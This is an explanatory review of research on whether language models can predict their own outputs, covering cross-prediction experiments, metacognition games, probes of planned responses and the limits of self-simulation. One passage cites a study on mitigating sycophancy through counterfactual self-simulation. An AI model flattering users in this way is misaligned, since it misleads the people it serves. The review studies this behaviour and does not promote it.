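GPT-4o scored 32.6% on Binder and colleagues' questions, just above the baseline of always guessing the most common answer. No other model beat that baseline without training on the task. Binder and colleagues also ran GPT-4o on the Situational Awareness Dataset, where it scored 0.47 overall but 0.26 on Predict Tokens, a task similar to their own questions. Adding a "situating prompt" raised the Predict Tokens score to only 0.27.

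Newer models score higher on some tests, though the tests differ. Naphade and colleagues asked models to name a particular word of their own answer, from the first to the tenth, without written reasoning. Accuracy ranged from 38.2% for Hermes 4 405B to 60.4% for Llama 3.3 70B, with GPT-4o at 55.8%. General ability doesn't explain the ranking, as Gemini 3 Flash Preview scored 42.6% and the older, smaller GPT-4o mini scored 50.6%. These are raw accuracies, and common words can be easy to guess. In Binder and colleagues' test, GPT-4o failed to beat the baseline on the third word of its output even after training.

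Ezra and colleagues also found that larger models were not consistently better across their three tests. The small Qwen 2.5 7B averaged 58% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 50%. Larger models did better only at sorting questions by difficulty. They ordered about 70% of pairs correctly, compared with about 60% for smaller models. General knowledge of question difficulty helps most on this test. On the same test, four reasoning models averaged 68.3% and their non-reasoning counterparts 68.7%.

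### Acting on a forecast

A model that can predict its own answer should also be able to avoid it. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) tests this with a game that doesn't ask the model to report on itself, which it might refuse to do. The model first answers a multiple-choice question. In a new context, it gets the same question with the message "Your answer was incorrect. Choose a different answer." The message doesn't include the earlier answer, so the model has to predict what it would have chosen.

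Some answers change merely because the prompt is different. Ackerman measured this with a neutral message saying that the response had been "lost in transmission", and scored each model by

normalized lift = (change rate in the game − neutral change rate) / (1 − neutral change rate)

If a model changes 20% of its answers after the neutral message and 50% in the game, its lift is 0.30 / 0.80, or about 0.38. Many of the models had a positive lift, and newer and larger ones generally did better. But even the best changed only about half as many answers as they should have.

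A model could also raise its change rate without anticipating anything, by choosing at random, picking an implausible option or making its choice noisier. Ackerman checked for each of these in the models whose token probabilities were available. Random choice would leave accuracy at chance level on questions the model had first got wrong. A model that picked implausible options would not favor its original second choice, and a noisier choice would spread the probabilities more evenly over the options. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini showed an increase that none of these could explain on both the science questions and the obscure-fact questions. When GPT-4.1 changed its answer, it took its original second choice 56.7% of the time on the science questions and 70.8% on the factual ones, according to *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the game. Choosing at random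 among the three remaining options would give 33%.

These models changed their answers more often when they had been unsure at first. This fits poorly with the idea that they identify their old answer and avoid it, because a confident answer should be the easiest to anticipate. Every model also changed its answer less than 75% of the time, a rate it could have reached without predicting its earlier choice, by picking at random among the four options. Ackerman concludes that if the models do simulate themselves, they do it differently from people.

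In a second game, a model could answer a question itself or pass it to a teammate whose record it had seen. A model that can foresee its own errors should pass the questions it would get wrong to its teammate. Ackerman measured how closely these decisions followed the model's earlier results, after controlling for visible signs of difficulty such as question length. The correlation did not exceed 0.3 for any of the 17 models. This is partly because the game changed the behavior being predicted. When models chose to answer a question, their answer differed from their original one nearly 30% of the time.

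When Grok 3 passed on a question, it sometimes volunteered what it would have answered. On short factual questions, these statements often matched its original answers. But when it played the first game with the same set of questions, it changed its answers no more often than after the neutral message.

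## Testing whether a model predicts itself better than another model does

A predictor can forecast a target model's behavior well by using general patterns in how language models usually behave, whether or not it shares the target's weights. To test whether shared weights help, a researcher has to give a different model the same kind of examples of the target's behavior to learn from, then compare the two predictors' forecasts. Binder and colleagues ran this comparison in 2024, and much of the later work either repeats their design or disputes their interpretation of the result.

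### The cross-prediction design

M1 is the target model, and M2 is the other model that tries to predict it. Binder and colleagues first ran M1 on prompts from six datasets, which included unfinished Wikipedia sentences, lists of countries and colors to continue, school science questions, and dilemmas about gaining money or power. From each answer they extracted a simple property, such as its second character or whether it began with a vowel. This produced about 30,000 examples, each pairing a question about M1's answer to a hypothetical prompt with the correct reply. They then fine-tuned M1, which means they continued its training on this small, specialized set of examples.

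Next they fine-tuned M2 on the same number and mix of examples about M1. Because fine-tuning had slightly changed M1's behavior, they took these examples from the fine-tuned M1. M2 therefore learned from the behavior it would have to predict, which should have given it a slight advantage over M1.

Finally, both models predicted M1's answers on six datasets they had not trained on, including lists of animals, sentences from stories and multiple-choice exam questions. The properties they predicted were the same as in training, but memorizing M1's habits on the training datasets would not be enough to predict them. For example, a model might learn to give the second character of a Wikipedia continuation and then have to give the second character of the next animal in a list.

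M2 controls for what a model can learn about M1 from examples. If M1 favors common animals or usually picks the cautious option, M2 has had the same chance to learn that pattern. A better score for M1 then suggests that M1 is using information that the examples don't contain. Binder and colleagues say that a model introspects on a fact about itself if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model, given the first model's training data and the same question, does not. They could not give M2 all of M1's training data, so they assumed that thousands of examples of M1's behavior would work about as well.

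### Results in both directions

If M1 beats M2 at predicting M1, it may simply be the better forecaster. Binder and colleagues therefore also swapped the roles, so that each model in a pair served once as the target. To see why this helps, suppose that accuracy is the sum of the predictor's general skill, the target's predictability, and a bonus *a* that applies only when a model predicts itself:

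accuracy of *i* predicting *j* = skill of *i* + predictability of *j* + (*a* if *i* = *j*)

The results for Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o were:

| Target | Llama 3.1 70B as predictor | GPT-4o as predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 36.6% | 49.4% |

Adding the two self-predictions and subtracting the two cross-predictions cancels skill and predictability, because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only 2*a* is left:

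*a* = (48.5 + 49.4 − 31.8 − 36.6) / 2 ≈ 14.8 percentage points

The same equations give a value for Llama's general skill at this task that is about 2 points higher than GPT-4o's. That difference is far too small to explain why Llama predicted itself 16.7 points better than GPT-4o predicted Llama. It also can't explain why GPT-4o predicted itself 12.8 points better than Llama predicted GPT-4o, because Llama's greater skill would shrink that gap.

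GPT-4 also had a clear advantage in predicting itself. GPT-3.5's advantage was only 0.8 points, and it disappeared on new prompts from the datasets used in training. Binder and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 was too weak to work out both its answer and a property of that answer without writing anything down.

Giving M2 more examples did not close the gap. When Binder and colleagues varied the number from 1,000 to 30,000, GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama stopped improving after about 10,000, at 35.2%. This is slightly higher than the 31.8% in the main comparison, but still more than 13 points below Llama's accuracy in predicting itself. With GPT-4 as the target, GPT-4o leveled off at about 36%, while GPT-4 predicted itself with 49.6% accuracy.

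Two results count against the possibility that M1 knew more about itself from the start, perhaps from descriptions in its training text. Before fine-tuning, only GPT-4o beat the most-common-answer baseline, and only slightly. Training on its own behavior also improved a model's forecasts far more than cross-training improved the other model's. Binder and colleagues also resampled the test prompts so that the answers were about as varied as before training, because fine-tuning might have made M1's answers less varied and so easier to guess. The result held. Less varied answers should in any case have helped M2 as well, since both models were predicting the same answers.

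The wording of the questions is a more serious problem. M2's training questions still asked what "you" would answer, although the correct replies described M1. Binder and colleagues expected M2 to adapt over tens of thousands of examples, and their early experiments supported this. But if M2 reverted to predicting its own answers on unfamiliar datasets, it would have been right only where the two models agreed, and some of M1's advantage would come from the wording.

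The advantage held for most of the datasets and properties, but all of them involved short answers. The models mostly failed to beat the baseline on properties of longer texts, and Llama had no advantage in predicting whether being asked "Are you sure?" would change its answer.

### Probabilities the models never saw in training

Each training example contained only the answer M1 gave at temperature zero, so neither model saw how probable that answer was or what else M1 might have said. Binder and colleagues then checked whether the forecasts still reflected M1's probabilities at temperature 1. They used 1,000 prompts held out of training and the grouped error measure described earlier, which they call the mean absolute deviation.

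Training Llama on its own behavior reduced the deviation for the second character of its animal names from 23.0 percentage points to 8.7, while cross-training reduced it only to 21.3. The self-trained model's forecasts also followed the probabilities of the second and third most common characters.

We would expect this pattern if the self-trained model arrives at an answer much as a copy would and then reads the character from that answer. Ordinary uncertainty could also produce part of the pattern. A predictor that is unsure which answer is most likely will spread its forecasts over the plausible ones, which are often answers that the target occasionally gives. But the cross-trained model could also have done this, and its forecasts were far less accurate.

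The three deviations come from one property on one dataset. GPT-4o had an advantage in calibration on all four properties that Binder and colleagues tested. Llama's advantage was clear for the first word and the second character, but not for whether its choice matched an ethical stance or fell within a given set of options.

### The similarity explanation

Swapping the roles of two models controls for differences in skill, but not for how closely the predictor resembles the target. In the equation above, *a* is the difference between matched and mismatched pairs, and the models in a mismatched pair also differ in their training text and possibly in their architecture. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) argue in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* that these differences could produce the whole effect. Models with similar training behave similarly, so one can predict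 the other fairly well. No model resembles the target more than the target itself, so the target would be the best predictor even if being the same model added nothing.

The study needed pairs of models that ranged from almost identical to quite different. It used 21 open models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, OLMo 2 and Mistral families, with between 1.5 billion and 405 billion parameters. Some of the OLMo models were seed variants, which differ only in the random numbers from which training started. Other pairs consisted of a model before and after its training as an assistant, two models from one family, or two unrelated models. If only similarity matters, a model's accuracy in predicting itself should fit the trend across these pairs, whereas privileged access should raise its accuracy above that trend.

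Song and colleagues did no fine-tuning. Their first task used 1,048 pairs of sentences, mostly differing in a single feature that makes one grammatical and the other not, as in "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". They measured each model's preference directly, from the probability it assigns to each sentence:

direct preference = log *P*(sentence 1) − log *P*(sentence 2)

A model that gives the first sentence ten times the probability of the second has a direct preference of ln 10, or about 2.3. The researchers also asked the model which sentence was better English, or whether each was acceptable. The stated preference is also a difference in log probabilities, computed from the possible replies. When a question showed both sentences, the researchers averaged over both orders to cancel out any habit of choosing the first.

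They then correlated each model's stated preferences between paired sentences with its own direct preferences and with those of other models. They kept only the 294 pairs on which at least 5% of the models disagreed, because pairs on which nearly all the models gave the same answer could not reveal a self-advantage.

The models were accurate by both methods, but the two methods often disagreed about individual pairs. Even within one model, the correlation between stated and direct preferences never exceeded 0.25. The more alike two models' direct preferences were, the better the stated preferences of one matched the direct preferences of the other. Song and colleagues detected no additional effect of being the same model. A model's stated preferences matched its own direct preferences no better than they matched those of a seed variant, an assistant version or another family member, within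 the margin of error. The correlation was significantly lower only for unrelated models, by 0.03.

Once they adjusted for how similar the models' direct preferences were, the result slightly reversed, with correlations about 0.05 higher for pairs from the same family and for unrelated pairs than for a model paired with itself. This adjustment assumes a linear trend between similarity and correlation. A model's direct preferences correlate perfectly with themselves, so every self-pair lies at the end of the line, and a trend that flattened out near the end would make self-pairs appear to have the same deficit. The comparison with seed variants depends much less on this assumption because seed variants lie close to the self-pairs.

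The second task was to choose between two possible next words. It used four sets of 1,000 items, drawn from Wikipedia, recent news, grammatical nonsense and random sequences of words. In the nonsense and random sets neither word is correct, so different models are less likely to agree, and any advantage a model has in predicting itself should be easier to detect. Song and colleagues again found that models predicted similar models better, with no additional advantage when a model predicted itself.

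### What the two experiments leave open

Song and colleagues make three objections to the earlier study. Its models showed strong signs of introspection only after fine-tuning, so the results don't show that the ability arises in ordinary training. It did not control for how similar the models were. Its tasks also differed from those researchers use to study introspection in people, such as judging grammar.

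The most serious objection to the self-advantage concerns the similarity between predictor and target. Binder and colleagues' experiment shows that a fine-tuned model can predict its own short answers better than a cross-trained model from another family can, but it does not show how well a close relative of the target would have done with the same training.

The objection about fine-tuning matters less because Binder and colleagues also found almost no sign of this ability in models that hadn't been fine-tuned. The two studies agree on that point, and a null result from those models doesn't show what a fine-tuned model can do.

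Song and colleagues asked models which sentence is better English or which word is a better continuation, but never asked them to predict what they would write. They treat this as introspection because linguists take people's judgments about sentences as evidence of what those people implicitly know. But a model might answer from what it has read about grammar and still be able to predict its own output if asked. The closest controls, the seed variants, were also fairly small, with 7 or 13 billion parameters, and models below 70 billion parameters did worse when questioned than when measured directly. An analysis of only the largest models gave the same result, but it included no seed variants. Song and colleagues acknowledge that introspection might still appear in another setting, such as in larger commercial models.

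In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) combined fine-tuning with closely related models, using a task about internal activity instead of answers. The target model, Llama 3.1 8B, has many features, which are patterns of activity that respond to particular kinds of text, such as names of cities. The researchers trained an explainer model to take a feature as input and describe what the feature responds to. Another language model then scored each description against a reference description, from 0 to 100.

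| Explainer | Features kept out of training | Activity on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the target) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, assistant version | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |

The scores for activity on ordinary text use a different measure, so they can be compared only with one another. Li and colleagues present their results as evidence of privileged access, because the target beat both Qwen3 8B and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B. But the target's two close relatives scored at least as high as it did when judged against the reference descriptions. On the other measures, which test how well a description predicts the internal activity, the assistant version scored 2 to 3 points below the target, while Llama 3 8B scored within about half a point of it. Li and colleagues also report that explainers do better the more they resemble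 the target.

Their results also suggest that much of the unrelated 70B model's disadvantage came from the different format of its internal activity, which required the researchers to add a conversion step. When the conversion started out random, the 70B model scored 63.9 on the features kept out of training. When they first trained the conversion to match the two models' activity, it scored 74.1.

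### Comparisons from 2026

Naphade and colleagues compared models without fine-tuning them, using a benchmark of 796 items in four tasks. Two are the word-prediction task (200 items) and the ethical dilemmas (196 items) described earlier. The word-prediction task uses creative-writing prompts, and the forecast must match the actual word, ignoring capitals and punctuation. In the third task, a model sees one of its own responses and has to pick which of several paraphrased prompts produced it. In the fourth, it writes ten clues to a secret word, and a new instance has to guess the word.

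Other models then made the same forecasts about each target. On average, models did better with themselves as the target (*p* = 0.021). If there were no self-advantage, chance would produce a difference this large only about 2% of the time. The *p*-value does not measure how large the advantage is.

It is also unclear which models' scores the comparison averages. The main text describes the mean score of all the other models, but the chart's caption describes an average of the best-scoring ones. A model can beat the mean of all the others even if several of them predict it better than it predicts itself, so beating the best would be much stronger evidence. The averages also hide any effect of similarity between models. The list includes three models from OpenAI and three from Google, so a breakdown by pair could have shown whether models from the same company predict one another better than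 models from different companies do.

The samples are small for detecting differences of a few points. With 200 items and an accuracy of 55%, the standard error is √(0.55 × 0.45 / 200), or about 3.5 points. The clue task adds little evidence because every model scored above 90%. The paraphrase task is hard to interpret because the paper describes a choice among five prompts in one place and among three in another. Random guessing would score 20% with five prompts and 33% with three, and most of the models scored between 36% and 47%. The paper also gives the word positions as one to ten in the main text but one to three in the appendix.

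Naphade and colleagues tried to choose prompts on which models differ. They generated 750 dilemmas and kept only those on which three judge models disagreed strongly. For the other tasks, they checked that the models' responses differed in overall meaning. This is weaker evidence that the models differ in the behavior being predicted, because two different stories may both have "the" as their third word.

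Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, returned to the fine-tuning design and found that models had no advantage in predicting themselves. They trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change a model's behavior. Each model was trained once on data about itself and once on data about the other, and in both cases the cross-trained model did as well as the self-trained one. Similarity between the models can't have mattered much here, since they come from different families. The predictor was given the target's original conversation, and this and the training examples seem to have been enough for either model to predict the target's behavior.

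Karvonen and colleagues describe earlier results as mixed on a related task, predicting how a hint in the prompt will influence a model. Li and colleagues found that models had an advantage in predicting themselves, but Binder and colleagues found none. When models predicted rates of behavior over many situations, Blandfort and Pawar found an advantage of only 0.02 in correlation.

### What a self-advantage would say about the model

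Lindsey, discussing the results of Binder and Song together, accepts that a model predicts itself better than other models predict it. He attributes this to the model's access to its own learned abstractions, the internal categories it uses to process text. A predictor that sorts prompts into the same categories as the target will tend to give the same answers. He thinks neither study shows that a model is explicitly aware of how it processes anything. He would call the ability self-modeling and reserve the word "introspection" for access to current internal states.

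He gives an example of self-knowledge that needs no such access. In an earlier case study, the mechanism a model uses to recognize that it knows a person or thing appeared to be separate from those that retrieve facts about it. A model built this way can correctly say that it knows who someone is without examining what it knows about them.

How much privileged access the evidence supports also depends on what the outside observer is allowed to do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, compares the model with an observer who analyzes only its behavior. Its hypothesis is that, under suitable prompting or training, a model can use internal information that such an observer could not reliably recover. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposes a stricter definition, which requires a process more reliable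 than any available to a third party using the same amount of computation or less. Lindsey prefers this definition to the one Binder and colleagues use.

The same forecast can count as privileged under one version of the test but not the other. Llama predicted properties of its own answers, such as the second character, with 48.5% accuracy. An outsider allowed to run Llama on the prompt can read the second character off the answer and be right almost every time, using about the same amount of compute. Llama's forecast would then not count as privileged under the stricter version, but it still might if the outsider has only past records of Llama's behavior.

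### What a convincing control needs

The model predicting itself and the model it is compared with need the same information. Otherwise, a self-report can seem to rely on privileged access when it doesn't, as work on sampling temperature shows. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), Comsa and Shanahan (2025) reported that a model could correctly identify its own temperature after writing a sentence. This looked like introspection because temperature is an internal setting. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* describes a control in which other models judge the temperature from the same prompt and sentence. The models judged their own temperature no better than that of other models. Their reports followed the style of the sentence, which any reader can see, rather than the setting itself.

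The rival also has to be nearly identical to the target, so that similarity can't explain the result. The two models that Kadavath and colleagues compared in 2022 were fairly similar, and their average self-advantage was only about 0.013. Models that differ only in their random seed are a closer match. Another option is to fine-tune one model into two slightly different versions and train each to predict both. In a related experiment, Binder and colleagues changed a model's behavior with further training and found that its predictions of its own behavior tended to follow the change.

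Self-simulation is hard to test with near-identical models. A model that predicts by working out its own answer and reporting a property of it will also be right about any other model that usually answers the same way. If two models almost always agree, each will predict the other almost as well as itself, even if both are simulating themselves. A tie between them is therefore weak evidence against self-simulation, unless the test uses prompts on which their answers differ.

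Suppose that two such models answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions and agree on 950. Each predicts M1's answers by working out what it would answer itself, and each is right about its own answers 80% of the time. M1 then scores 80%. Its near-twin also scores 80% on the 950 questions where they agree, but on the other 50 it is right about M1 only when it is wrong about itself, which is 20% of the time, so its total is 77%. Each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so an experimenter could easily miss the difference. On the 50 questions alone, M1 scores 80% and its near-twin 20%. If both models relied only on what they had learned from examples of M1's behavior, they would do about equally well on those 50.

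When near-twins disagree on a question, neither model is likely to strongly favor an answer. Rounding differences may then change M1's answer from one run to the next, even at temperature zero. The researcher therefore has to run both models several times on every question and keep only the questions on which each model gives a stable answer and the two answers differ. To find enough of these, the researcher has to start with far more than 1,000 questions.

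## How far a model can simulate its copy before answering

In self-simulation, a model works out its own answer to the copy's prompt and then reports a property of that answer. This can succeed only as far as the model can compute the answer before it has to reply.

### Two steps inside one calculation

A language model passes text through a stack of layers (80 in Llama 3.1 70B), each of which transforms the numbers it receives from the layer before. One pass through the stack, called a forward pass, produces the probabilities for a single next token.

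Binder and colleagues suggest that self-simulation takes two steps within one forward pass. In the "Near the summits of Mount" example, earlier layers would compute the word "Fuji" and later layers would extract its second letter, "u". They offer this as speculation because they didn't examine the models' internal activity. In online discussion of the paper, they said that GPT-3.5 could repeat its own answers fairly well but struggled to extract properties from them, which fits the two-step account if the second step is the one that fails.

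Readers objected in the same discussion that training may only have taught the models to ignore the words "if you were asked". The question about "your response" would then become "What is the second character of the answer to this prompt?", which a model can answer without any notion of itself. It would use the same two-step reasoning as when it names the mother of the 42nd US president without first writing "Bill Clinton". On this view, a model predicts itself well because it is answering the same prompt with a small addition.

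The researchers agreed that the hypothetical wording may not matter much, but replied that a model using this shortcut can still learn facts about itself. People similarly learn about their moral views by imagining the trolley problem and asking themselves whether they would pull the lever. A model learns most about itself from questions on which models differ, such as whether it would recommend charging subscription fees.

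The two sides largely agree about what the model may be computing but disagree about whether to call it introspection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) accepts that self-simulation gives a model privileged access, but argues that introspection in a strong sense also requires the model to represent its own internal states as states, which simulation doesn't require. The paper notes that nobody calls it introspection when a model classifies a review as positive, even though the model also reads that result off its internal activity.

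### Why long answers are out of reach

The probability of a complete answer with tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, given the prompt *x*, is a product:

*P*(answer) = *P*(*y*₁ | *x*) × *P*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × … × *P*(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁)

A single forward pass gives only the first factor, because the second depends on *y*₁, which the software draws after the pass has finished. To write a 500-token story, an 80-layer model makes 500 passes. That is 40,000 layers in sequence, and the software draws a token after every 80. A predictor that has to reply immediately gets only 80 layers before its first token. It can process all the tokens of its prompt in parallel, but this doesn't let it compute a longer chain of dependent steps.

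Some properties of a long answer depend on words that the model predicting it never generates. For example, if the copy opens a detective story with a description of the town, the detective's name may depend on that description. In early experiments, Binder and colleagues asked models to predict the name of the main character in a 500-word detective story they would write, the sentiment of a film review, and the length of an answer. Most models did no better than always guessing the most common answer.

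Some of these tests were hard to pass for other reasons. One question was about the length of a short paragraph on photosynthesis, and the longest option was "more than 20" words. Almost any paragraph is longer than that, so the baseline is nearly always right on such questions and no predictor could do much better. The film review had to express strong approval or disapproval, but the prompt gave only the film's title, year, country, genre and director, which gives a model little basis for choosing between them.

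The length of the answer also can't explain every failure. The models did poorly at predicting whether their answers to multiple-choice questions would be correct and whether an opinion in the prompt had influenced them. In the published examples of both tasks, the answer is a single letter. But whether an answer is correct depends on a fact that the model may not know, and to predict the influence of an opinion, the model has to compare its answers to two prompts.

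A model might predict some properties of a long answer without simulating it. In the online discussion, one reader pointed out that people who dislike violent films can predict that they will review one badly without imagining the review. A model with an accurate description of its own tastes could do the same. The researchers replied that another model with the same observations could learn the same fact, so this kind of prediction need not give a model an advantage over others in predicting itself.

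### Information about the answer before the first word

A single forward pass can still contain information about the rest of an answer. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) recorded models' internal activity at the end of a prompt and then let them answer at temperature zero. They trained probes, which are small separate networks, to predict properties of the answer from this activity. They tested base and assistant versions of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The probes did better than chance at predicting the length of the answer, the animal that would appear in a story and the option the model would choose after a short explanation. The probes were less accurate on new datasets for the same tasks, but still worked.

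The models themselves were much worse at predicting length. Dong and colleagues asked them to estimate the length of their answers in tokens, then compared the estimates with previously recorded answers. For base models the rank correlation was close to zero, and most assistant versions did only slightly better. The comparison favors the probes, which learned from thousands of measured answers, while the assistant versions had no examples. The results show that models don't report this information when simply asked, but training might teach them to.

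A probe can also succeed by using information in the prompt, even if the model has no plan for its answer. Any reader could predict a long reply to a prompt that says "Explain in detail". Singh and colleagues found this problem in two other studies, which had asked models to predict labels derived from their own internal activity. Probes given only the input words, before any layer had processed them, did at least as well as the models. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, probes for reply length and story animals did poorly in the earliest layers, so the input words alone were not enough. But the later layers may only be working out what the prompt asks for, which another model could do equally well.

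Other researchers have predicted several kinds of behavior from a model's internal activity. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) reports that a probe can predict, before the first output token, whether a model will decline to answer a question or make a formatting error. Despite the title, the model does not make these predictions itself. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), probes predicted the types of events that would come later in a story. For the next event, they improved on a forecast from base rates by 0.19 to 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the model. The gain generally shrank with distance but remained detectable at least four events ahead in all four models tested.

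There is also evidence that a model can use a stored plan when it reports on its own answer. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, gave models open requests such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and sampled 50 answers to each. The assistant version repeated the same topic across its answers far more often than the base version did. The researchers then asked Llama 3.1 70B to answer such a request and report whether someone else had inserted the opening words of its answer. While it did this, they replaced its stored internal activity for the user's message with activity from a request about a specific topic, such as haggis. The model then wrongly reported that its own freely written opening had been inserted. The replacement had this effect for all eight kinds of request, although the best moment to make it varied.

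The researchers could also make the model accept an opening it had not written. When they inserted an opening about a specific topic, the model gave a probability of 0.56 to 0.99 that the opening was not its own. After they replaced the stored activity with activity that matched the inserted topic, this probability fell below 0.01 for four of the five topics and to 0.16 for the other. The model evidently compares the text with what it had been about to write. This is easier than predicting a copy's behavior, because the text already exists and the plan comes from the same conversation.

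### Predicting where a reasoning copy will end up

A copy that reasons before deciding seems especially hard to simulate, because its reasoning is a long text. But Naphade and colleagues claim that models can foresee the outcome of that reasoning. As evidence, they report that GPT-5.2's forecasts of its choices in ethical dilemmas were much closer to its average over ten reasoned runs than its direct answers were. For the forecasts, they asked the model for the probabilities that a "future version of yourself" would give after reasoning, and told it to focus on its own biases and tendencies.

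Hedging alone could make the forecasts score better. The table adds more forecasts to the earlier example, in which the reasoned average for option A is 0.7. Lower Kullback–Leibler divergences are better.

| Forecast for option A | Description | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Confident direct answer | 0.78 |
| 0.745 | Direct answer moved halfway to 0.5 | 0.005 |
| 0.50 | No information | 0.08 |
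| 0.40 | Leans toward the wrong option | 0.18 |

For the direct answer, the calculation is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.99) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.01), or −0.24 + 1.02. The large penalty comes from option B, which the direct answer gave 1% and the reasoning copy gave 30%. Even a forecast that leans toward the wrong option scores better.

A better control would move each direct answer toward 0.5 by a fixed proportion. The researcher would choose the proportion on one set of dilemmas, then use another set to compare the adjusted answers and the model's forecasts with the answers it gives after reasoning. If the forecasts were closer, they would contain information that the direct answers lack. The clearest cases would be dilemmas in which reasoning reverses the direct answer. The adjustment never moves an answer past 0.5, so it can't predict a reversal, but a model that can foresee the result of its reasoning should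 sometimes predict one.

Naphade and colleagues also looked for a mechanism in a different model, Qwen3 32B. They studied attention, which determines how strongly each earlier token influences the current calculation. At layer 60, the model spread attention more evenly over earlier tokens with the forecasting prompt than with the direct prompt. Imposing this pattern on the run with the direct prompt reproduced 23.9% of the difference between the two answers. They conjecture that broader attention leads to a more careful analysis, as written reasoning would. But a model that was only hedging might show the same pattern, and the forecasting prompt has longer instructions, which alone gives attention more tokens to spread over.

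A model's immediate answer is also a strong baseline for predicting which answer a copy will choose after reasoning. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports a test in which a model had to answer forecasting questions without reasoning. On 67% of the questions, and on 56% of a set from early 2026, its answer matched the one it most often gave after reasoning. Predicting that reasoning never changes the answer would therefore be correct at the same rates.

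Some decisions seem to form before the reasoning starts. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained a probe to predict whether a reasoning model would use a tool, and in some cases it succeeded before the first token of reasoning. When they pushed the model's internal activity toward the opposite decision, its choice flipped in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test. The written reasoning often justified the new choice.

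Other answers appear only as the reasoning proceeds. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) used tasks such as counting digits to decide whether a total is odd or even. Probes could read the exact answer from the model's internal activity only one step before the reasoning ended. For Qwen3 32B, early probes were less accurate than the model was when it answered without reasoning. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) warns that a probe that succeeds just before the answer is written may be detecting only the word the model is about to write. In one test, a probe could not read the final answer 16 tokens before the model first wrote it in its conclusion, but was right 85.7% of the time one token before. The paper describes a different model and task where this explanation fails.

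A copy's choice therefore seems most predictable when the model mostly determines it while reading the prompt, as it may when deciding whether to use a tool. When the answer depends on steps that don't fit into one forward pass, a predictor that has to reply immediately has no computed answer to report, even with the same weights.

### Writing the simulation out

Writing before predicting removes the limit on depth, because each token the predictor writes feeds into the next pass. The predictor can draft the copy's whole answer and then check the draft for the property in question, such as the detective's name or the length of a paragraph.

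Sampling is still random, so a draft is only one of the answers the copy might give. Suppose a shop's assistant grants a refund in 70% of its runs. A predictor that writes one draft and reports the result matches a new run 58% of the time. If it writes three independent drafts and reports the majority, it is right about 61% of the time, and with nine drafts about 66%. More drafts bring it closer to 70%, the best possible score. But drafts in a single conversation aren't independent, because the model has the earlier ones in its context and may repeat the first draft or deliberately vary it.

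A predictor can avoid both problems by running the copy. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026), models could send a modified prompt to themselves through their own API. The models overwhelmingly failed to estimate what they would have decided under different circumstances. The call returned an actual decision, so they no longer had to forecast one. But it uses as much compute as a test run, so it saves nothing where running the copy is the main use of compute.

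### Why a quoted prompt may not reproduce the copy's state

Self-simulation also assumes that the model processes a quoted prompt much as the copy processes the real one. The work of Asvin G. and Lindsey gives reason to doubt this. They measured how uncertain models are about the next token, using entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability of token *i*. Entropy is zero when the model is certain and ln *k* when *k* tokens are equally likely. For the assistant version of Llama 3.1 70B, the median entropy was 0.02 on its own side of a conversation and 1.74 on ordinary web text, equivalent to about 1.02 and 5.7 equally likely tokens.

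Web text differs from a chat in many ways, so another test had five models answer the same 20 prompts and then read one another's answers. Each was most certain when reading its own. Llama also read the text in the assistant's turn, in the user's turn, and without any chat format. Its own text produced the lowest entropy in each position, and the assistant's turn lowered it further. The base version of Llama showed no special response to its own text, so further training as an assistant seems to produce the difference. The difference was near zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and grew to between 0.1 and 0.4 in those with about 70 billion.

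A forecasting question normally places the copy's prompt inside a user's message. If the copy is in the middle of a conversation, the user's message also quotes the copy's earlier replies, and the model processes them with more uncertainty there than it would in its own turn. A simulation based on this quotation might spread its probabilities too widely. The most likely answer could still be the same, so a forecast of a single answer may lose less accuracy than a forecast of probabilities.

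Asvin G. and Lindsey did not test forecasts, so this is an inference from their results. Their prompts were simple, and the models were much less capable than the best ones. They also say they don't know how the effect behaves in an agent's context, which mixes the agent's own text with large amounts of material from tools and documents.

### When the copy is also predicting

Simulation becomes circular when the copy's behavior depends on what it expects the predicting model to do. Suppose two copies each have to choose red or blue without communicating, and both win if their choices match. The first tries to simulate the second, which is simulating the first, and so on.

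A model and its copy cannot each simulate the other's full reasoning in a finite computation. Suppose each writes out the other's reasoning before it chooses, and each one's reasoning is *n* tokens long. Those *n* tokens would have to include the other's *n* tokens plus at least one for the choice, so *n* would have to be at least *n* + 1, which is impossible. Simulation within a single forward pass is also limited, by the number of layers. If each level of simulation took 20 layers, an 80-layer model could fit at most four levels. At some level, the model has to stop simulating and guess, for example by using the color it would name by default.

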